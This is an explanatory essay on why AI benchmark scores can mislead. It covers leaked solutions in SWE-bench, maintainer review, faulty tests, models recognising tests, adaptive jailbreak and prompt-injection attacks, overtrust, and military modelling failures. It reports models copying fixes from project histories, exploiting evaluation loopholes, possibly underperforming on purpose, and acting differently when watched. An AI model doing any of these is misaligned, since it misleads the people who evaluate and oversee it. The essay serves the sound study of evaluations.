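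A test environment can also give help that real work would not, such as a project history that already contains the fix for the bug. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, because some models had copied solutions from these histories.

Leaks of this kind don't always matter much. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in the results of its Claude Opus 4.6 model on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 such solutions. It removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight.

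### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench accepts a proposed code change (a pull request, or PR) if it passes the hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer decides, and may refuse working code because it is hard to read or breaks something else. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examines how far the two verdicts differ.

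Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had already accepted. For each change, they either said they would merge it or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR did not tell them who had written each change, but acknowledges they could sometimes have guessed, because the human fixes were already in the projects and AI code has recognisable patterns.

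METR needed the human fixes as a baseline because maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge. Across the three projects, the gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

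Maintainers rejected some changes only for style or for not meeting the project's coding standards. Others passed the tests but had more serious faults, either damaging other code or not fixing the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 did little better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was worse than that of the Claude models. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being fit to merge. Scores were again roughly half the test scores.

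The choice of grader greatly affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is more confident in the direction of this difference than in its size, because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length for a precise estimate.

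METR does not conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also fix many style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. All the agents used the same harness, and newer models may do better.

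The size of the gap is also less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests, because METR calculated that error as if the 68% acceptance rate were exact. The rate is based on only 47 human fixes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and about 30 at the high end. It is probably real, but 24 points isn't a reliable correction for other models' scores.

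### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests required a function with a particular name, so an agent that fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

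The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model had kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes, which described the required feature. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Contamination was therefore raising scores while strict tests were lowering them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

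The audit also matters for METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failing changes across 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid change had failed. That is far below the audit's 59.4%, but neither group of tasks was a random sample, and OpenAI chose tasks where faulty tests were most likely.

To estimate how much the assumption might matter, suppose, generously, that 16% of METR's tasks had faulty tests, that every agent wrote working code for all of those tasks, that the tests rejected all of it, and that the maintainers would have merged it as readily as the code that passed. Their adjusted rate would then rise by nine or ten points, which would shrink the gap from 24 points to about 15 but not close it.

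Errors in opposite directions may cancel in a total, but they still distort comparisons. Let t be the share of an agent's changes that users would accept, r the share of acceptable changes that the grader rejects, and w the share of unacceptable changes that it passes. Then

score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)w.

If a grader rejects 20% of acceptable changes (r) and accepts 40% of unacceptable ones (w), an agent with 40% acceptable changes scores 56%, and one with 60% scores 64%. A real improvement of 20 points appears as 8 because the grader's errors multiply every difference by 1 − r − w, which is 0.4 here. When two thirds of an agent's changes are acceptable, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct, so checking only that agent's total would not reveal them.

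The error rates may also vary between models. A model whose typical fault is bad style, which tests don't check, will have a higher w than one whose typical fault is code that crashes. The first model could then rank higher even though a maintainer would merge fewer of its changes.

Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Many of the faults were again overly strict tests or missing requirements, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while in a parallel review, AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

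A model that failed every broken task could have scored no more than about 70%, so the models that reached 80.3% must have passed some of them. They may have inferred a missing requirement from the surrounding code, benefited from a weak test or already known the answer, and the score doesn't show which. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, ran a second audit and found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed.

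Graders also differ outside software. OpenAI designed GDPval, its test of professional tasks, for expert human reviewers, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report its results through GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader. They also give the example of a multiple-choice medical test, which rewards a model for always guessing even though a doctor would be better served by an admission of doubt. If the model doesn't know the answer to 20% of the questions and each has four options, guessing adds about five points to its score.

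### Tests that a model can recognise

The fourth premise can also fail because the system can tell a test from real use. The test environment may match real use in every respect the tester thought of, yet still contain some sign that it is a test. If the system responds to that sign, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

A simple calculation separates the two things that have to be true for this to matter. Suppose a model acts safely in a share a of the situations that it classifies as tests and a share b of those that it classifies as real. It classifies a share h of actual tests as tests, and also a share f of real uses. The test then overstates the rate of safe behaviour in use by

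(h − f)(a − b).

Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests (h) and mistakes 20% of real uses for tests (f). If it acts safely 99% of the time when it classifies a situation as a test (a) and 89% of the time otherwise (b), the measured rate of safe behaviour is 98% and the rate in use is 91%. The two rates are equal if the model can't tell tests from real use (h = f) or if it acts the same way regardless (a = b).

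A model can also do worse in a test than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because nothing it does there has consequences, or may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

Researchers have measured the first factor, recognition, more thoroughly than the second. Li and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who showed models 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test. They reported AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5. The best results among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

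Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer records, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model did best. For open models, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition improves steadily with size.

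These figures probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked it directly. They also depend on which real conversations the researchers could obtain. Li and colleagues used public collections, which are unlikely to match any company's traffic, and every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. The wording of the question also affects the results. GPT-5.4 classified almost none of the SWE-bench and GDPval tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from. A realistic task can evidently look like both useful work and part of a benchmark, so it is unclear which answer would determine how the model behaves.

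*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which uses simple classifiers to separate test prompts from real ones based on a model's internal activity. The classifiers achieved an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. This doesn't show that the models use the information. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal signals connected with recognising a test. A model's behaviour in tests can therefore differ from its behaviour in real use, though not necessarily by much in any given product.

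In 2026, developers still reported models recognizing tests as a problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety tests, calls rates of test recognition "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

Counting such remarks is an unreliable way to track the problem. Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor by that count, but its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, also described other analysis suggesting that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but that judgement concerned one model in early 2026 and would need checking for each new one. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish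 a recognition score beside every safety result, which would at least let readers see where the first factor is large.

### A list of attacks and an attacker

The billing assistant might also meet a customer who wants a refund they aren't owed. Testers usually prepare for such customers by running a fixed list of attacks against the system and reporting the share that succeed, which is an average over the list. A determined attacker needs only one attack that works, so the relevant figure for a system that faces one is the success rate of the best available attack, whether or not it is on the list. If it isn't, the average can be 0% even though the best attack succeeds every time.

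Even without a clever attacker, a test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Suppose testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the probability of seeing no success would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.3%, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt. The true rate may be far lower.

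At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts on the deployed system would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A public service with many thousands of users might receive 1,000 attempts quickly. If the true rate were ten times lower, at 0.03%, the chance would still be about 26%. To be 95% confident that the chance is no more than 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 sampled attacks without a success.

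All these figures hold only if real attackers draw their attempts from the same collection as the testers. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack in response, so the attempts differ from those in the test precisely because of what the defence blocks. The 0.3% bound does not apply to such attempts, and, as with the photographs of bills, a larger sample from the wrong collection would not help.

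Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Many papers have proposed defences, but a defence needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost none of these papers ran such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the better tests had produced better defences, Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks for 13 defences from three leading conferences. They circumvented all 13 and reduced accuracy substantially below what the original papers had claimed.

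They had picked the 13 to represent different ideas and reported every one they picked, so they had not singled out easy targets. Nearly all of the original papers included an adaptive test, but their writers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, which made it a fixed attack that was not adapted to the new one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, to turn it against its user. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The researchers attacked the defences with several automated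 methods and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest where both ran on the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle untrusted material, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that work through the prompt, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a specially trained model, the rates were 2% and 96%. Knowledge of the defence helped attackers but was not essential. Attacks on one system succeeded 76% of the time without it and 95% with it. On a selected set of cases, an automated method succeeded in 69%, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all.

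Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty automatic grader doesn't explain these numbers. But they allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Expecting 90% of ordinary misuse to succeed would therefore also be a closed-world assumption, though a pessimistic one. The researchers acknowledge that filters, one of the kinds of defence they broke, can still stop unsophisticated attempts.

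The figure a buyer needs depends on who is likely to attack and what they could gain. If most dishonest customers copy tricks they have seen online, a recent list of such tricks gives a fair estimate of how often they will succeed. But a skilled attacker has reason to spend weeks on an attack if one success exposes every customer's bank details, and the average success rate over a list is then nearly irrelevant. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan. That result should reassure a buyer more if the attackers in the benchmark could study the model and try again.

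An adaptive test can't prove that a system is secure either. It can prove that a defence can fail, but an attack may be unsuccessful only because the testers lacked skill, time or luck. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and say that the most testers can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. The billing company can limit what a successful attack would cost. If an employee has to approve every refund above £50, no single false claim can take more than that without a person seeing it, even if the company doesn't know the success rate of the best possible attack.

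## Overtrust in benchmark results

Requiring an employee to approve every refund above £50 takes up staff time at the billing company, so a manager who sees the assistant's 90% benchmark score may want to drop the rule. Whether dropping it is a mistake depends on how well the manager's trust matches the assistant's real performance.

Lee and See define overtrust in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty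 overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

The capability that matters to a benchmark's reader is performance under the conditions of use. If the assistant succeeds on 90% of test emails but 80% of real ones, a manager who relies on the 90% figure overtrusts it, even though the score is correct for the test. Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely a person's trust matches differences between a system's functions or between situations. A manager who expects 90% on every kind of email, with or without photographs, has trust with low specificity, even if 90% is the right average.

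The manager is an evaluator who misreads a score. An employee makes an operator's mistake by approving a refund because the assistant recommended it, even though the account on the screen shows no overpayment. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes this as automation bias, in which users defer to a system's output even when they have evidence against it. Training or a clearer screen may help the employee, but neither will correct the manager's estimate. Once the manager has removed the approval step, even an alert employee can't catch the assistant's errors.

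### When overtrust changes a decision

Suppose that checking one of the assistant's answers costs £1 and catches any error, while an uncaught error costs £8. If the assistant gets a share p of its answers wrong, leaving answers unchecked costs an average of £8 × p each. Dropping the checks therefore saves money only if p is below 1/8, or 12.5%.

| Error rate | Cost per 1,000 answers with checks | Cost without checks |
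|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the benchmark | £1,000 | £800 |
| 20%, as in real use | £1,000 | £1,600 |

A manager who relies on the benchmark drops the checks, expecting to save £200 per 1,000 answers, but loses £600 instead. The company may not notice the loss, because it also used the checks to track how often the assistant was wrong.

Overtrust changes the decision only when the break-even rate lies between the error rate in the test and the rate in use. If an uncaught error cost £4, the break-even rate would be 25%, and dropping the checks would be right at both error rates. If it cost £20, the break-even rate would be 5%, and keeping them would be right at both.

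### Extrapolating from a few answers

One cause of overtrust is the way people extrapolate from what they have seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, compare this with how people judge one another's expertise. Someone who has seen a model answer university physics questions may expect it to manage elementary mathematics too, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. This would be a sensible guess about a person, because people usually learn elementary mathematics before university physics, but a language model's abilities need not follow that order.

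Such guesses affect the mix of cases that a model faces in use. Let t(x, f) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not. A benchmark with a share p(x) of each question measures

Σ p(x) t(x, f),

while the success rate in use is

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f),

where h(x | f) is the share of each question among those that people choose to give to model f. The first mix is the same for every model, but the second depends on what people believe about the model in question.

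A more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users assume the second can do all mathematics and give it all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it gets a third of the questions wrong, although it can answer everything the first model can. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any such pair of models, some pattern of use would produce a similar reversal, provided neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show how often people follow such a pattern.

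To study how people generalise, researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers used a prediction model to find pairs that would lead to one. They collected 18,972 judgements. In one case, participants who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it then got wrong.

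Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on these judgements and used it to predict what people would expect of eight larger models. They then compared these expectations with the models' real answers, using a measure that penalises misplaced confidence more heavily for more cautious users. For users who would give a model any question they thought it had at least a 50% chance of getting right, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. For users who required 99% confidence, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

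The survey is good evidence that people generalize from success on one task to another in predictable ways, but weaker evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users more. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The participants also judged unnamed models after seeing a single answer, whereas a benchmark reader sees an average over hundreds of answers. The models are now old, and people may have since learned more about where such systems fail.

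### Missing conditions and incentives

Readers also overtrust scores when they see them without the conditions that produced them, as happened with Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. They are more likely to overtrust a precise figure. The 80.9% that was once the best published score on SWE-bench Verified looks clearly different from 80.1%, although with 500 tasks the 95% interval extends about 3.4 points either side, even for tasks of the same kind. Readers may also mistake a precise result about Python repairs for one about software work in general.

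High scores help developers sell their products, and a manager who recommended a product has a reason to believe its score. In the billing company, dropping the checks saves £1 per answer immediately, while another department may have to pay for the errors months later. Organisations that grade their own work face a similar temptation, as the US Air Force did when it counted the trucks destroyed under Igloo White, its sensor-guided bombing campaign in Laos. It is hard to say how much such motives add to overtrust, and the sellers of training data behind GDPx have the opposite incentive.

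### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that people can keep a mistaken belief about a tool even after using it for a while. For their randomised trial at METR, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers allowed AI on 136 randomly chosen tasks and forbade it on the other 110. When developers used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

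The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which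 may be why it felt faster.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, and AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Both results could be right. METR's developers already knew their code well, and Becker and colleagues think this familiarity and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. They warn against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

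The trial shows that people can know the work, use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. A manager who asks staff whether the assistant's performance matches its benchmark score may therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer. The trial does not directly test overtrust in benchmarks, since the participants' expectations could have come from many sources.

### What the follow-up changed

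METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction in task time to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

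METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The first trial had some selection too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

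This kind of selection lowers the measured benefit of AI. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and nothing on the other half. The average saving is 30%, but it falls to 20% if the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

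The follow-up does not overturn the 2025 result, but it removes the grounds for using that result as a forecast for current tools. Anyone who still quotes "19% slower" without the date, the tools and the type of developer is overtrusting a field trial much as others overtrust a benchmark. People have misused the new figure too. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented it as an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed. The 18% is a reduction in time and comes from ten people. If that reduction were accurate, output per hour would rise by about 22%.

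METR is considering several new designs, each with its own weakness. Setting the tasks in advance would stop developers from holding some back, but would recreate the artificial conditions of the earlier laboratory studies. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also solve that problem, but even more people might refuse to take part.

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as an elaborate dashboard for a minor project. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Seven people claimed at least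 a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and no wordier, he estimates that coding agents have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The evidence for a real speed-up has strengthened since 2025, but none of these studies measures its size well.

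### Release decisions

Companies and governments face a higher-stakes version of the billing manager's choice when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that these decisions partly depend on benchmarks and other evaluations. It also warns that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, and that tests miss risks from new kinds of task. Developers often set a risk threshold, which triggers particular precautions when a model exceeds it. But the report notes that there is no established way to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

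In 2025, several companies tested whether their new models could give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests could not rule this out, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. In effect, they interpreted the results under an open-world assumption. A later laboratory trial with novices was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

The danger in the billing example is a score that is too high, but in a test for dangerous abilities it is a score that is too low, because developers may release a model without safeguards if it wrongly appears harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

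### The case against distrust

Scores can also be too low for ordinary reasons. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discards reasoning that some products keep, and SWE-bench tests reject some correct repairs. Distrusting an accurate score can also waste money. If the billing assistant's real error rate is 10% and the manager refuses to believe it, the company spends £200 more than necessary on every 1,000 answers.

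Experts have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its earlier research found the same tendency in forecasts for three other benchmarks, among both experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction.

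These were forecasts of future scores, so they don't show that the scores understate what a model can do in an office. The same person can underestimate a future score and then overtrust it, for example by expecting 14% next year and, when the score turns out to be 33%, expecting the model to solve a third of the problems at work. Forecasts of scores haven't always been too low, either. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. Revenue is closer to real use than a score is, although it shows what customers pay for rather than how well the product works.

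General distrust would have helped the developers in METR's first trial but made the LiveCodeBench forecasts even worse. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score is no better, because some scores are already too low.

Research on older automation also suggests that distrustful people are not always more accurate. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who rated high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who rated low. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's capability, but say the idea needs further study. METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates accordingly, but accepts that they may have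 overcorrected or may do different work.

Distrust is therefore not reliably better calibrated than trust, but caution can still be the right policy. Suppose the billing manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant's real error rate is 10%, as in the benchmark, and a 30% chance that it is 20%. The expected cost of leaving 1,000 answers unchecked is 0.7 × £800 + 0.3 × £1,600 = £1,040, slightly more than the £1,000 cost of checking them. The manager should therefore keep the checks, even while believing that the benchmark score is probably right.

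The company can then use the checks to find out which rate is correct. It could check 100 randomly chosen answers and continue checking if it finds more than 12 errors. If the real rate is 20%, it will continue about 97% of the time. If the real rate is 10%, it will still continue about 20% of the time, even though it could have dropped the checks. That mistake costs £200 per 1,000 answers, a third of the cost of wrongly dropping the checks.

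## Military cases of closed-world modelling

The billing company can learn its assistant's real error rate by checking a hundred answers. Armed forces often can't check their models this way, because the war they prepare for may not come for years, if ever. They relied on models and simulations long before AI developers relied on benchmarks, and some of the failures are documented in detail.

The historian Paul Edwards describes the outlook behind this reliance in *The Closed World* (1996). Its first chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, uses "closed-world discourse" for the language, technologies and practices that supported a vision of centrally controlled, automated military power across the globe. Computers let engineers build vast real-time control systems and helped strategists picture world politics as a system they could manage with technology. Nuclear weapons strengthened this outlook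 because planners had no experience of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers and worked with simulations and assumed rules instead.

Edwards took the term "closed world" from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, not from Reiter's database logic. Hawkins used it for Shakespeare plays set in one enclosed place, such as a castle or a walled city, where the action consists of attempts to break in or get out. Its opposite is a "green world", a forest or meadow where natural and magical forces restore order. Edwards applied the term to the whole globe, where American leaders interpreted every conflict as part of the struggle with the Soviet Union. This still resembles a closed list of categories, because a local war with local causes had to count as a move by one side or the other, much as Dietterich's classifier had to assign a leaf to one of its 54 groups of insects.

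Tech Monitor (1997) praised the book for explaining why the military spent billions, as an act of faith, on an unproven machine. The book is less reliable about how well particular systems worked, and its opening example needs some correction.

### Igloo White and the grader

Operation Igloo White was the US Air Force's attempt between 1967 and 1972 to stop supplies from moving down the Ho Chi Minh Trail through southern Laos. Thousands of sensors along the trail responded to engine noise, body heat, movement and the smell of urine. A signal appeared as a white line on a map at a command centre in Thailand, where computers calculated its speed and direction. Staff radioed the coordinates to jets, whose computers guided them to the right square of the map. The centre could also release the bombs. The whole process normally took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

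Officials claimed that the operation had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, each carrying about 10,000 pounds of supplies, and up to 90% of the equipment sent down the trail. The operation cost about $1 billion a year. Edwards calculates that even if the claims were true, each truck cost around $100,000 to destroy, while a truck and its load were usually worth a few thousand dollars at most.

This case bears on premise 5, that the grader counts a success if and only if users get what they need. The Air Force wanted to reduce the supplies reaching South Vietnam, but it measured success by counting destroyed trucks. In 1971, a Senate subcommittee reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in the previous year than the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Daylight reconnaissance flights rarely found the wrecks. North Vietnamese forces and their allies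 had learned to set off the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks, then used the trail while the bombs fell on empty jungle. In 1972, they mounted a large offensive with tanks and artillery inside South Vietnam.

The offensive does not refute the 90% claim, because an army that loses nine loads in ten can still deliver 100 by sending 1,000. The Senate's comparison is stronger evidence, but it sets a year of claimed losses against the number of trucks believed to exist at one time, and North Vietnam could have imported replacements during the year. The missing wrecks are harder to explain. The official explanation was that the enemy dragged them into the jungle overnight. Anyone who accepted this could no longer use the photographs to check the claimed losses, because the absence of wrecks would fit any number of destroyed trucks.

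Aircrews' accounts were the only available measure of strike results in Igloo White's 1970–71 campaign, according to a report by CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history programme. Critics who describe Igloo White as a system that was evaluated by its own sensors are therefore only partly right. Air Force analysts thought the crews' accounts conservative. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews reported 2,586 strikes on moving trucks and 338 trucks destroyed, or about one for every eight strikes. They also reported 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. These figures cover only part of the bombing, so they can't confirm or refute the total of 35,000.

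The Air Force was assessing its own success. Its crews bombed where its sensors indicated targets, then judged the results themselves, often at night and from the air. The less flattering evidence came from daylight photographs and from an embassy outside the Air Force's chain of command.

Edwards drew his account of Igloo White from a 1976 book, two magazine articles and a later history of the war, rather than from Air Force records. He writes that some sensors were disguised as animal droppings, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that planners cancelled a sensor shaped like dog excrement. This discrepancy is trivial, but the CHECO report qualifies a more important part of the usual story.

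### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, traces the failure to a rounding error that grew the longer the battery stayed on.

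After the Patriot's radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a Scud. The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time, which the clock recorded as a whole number of tenths of a second. The computer had to convert this number into seconds but could hold only 24 binary digits.

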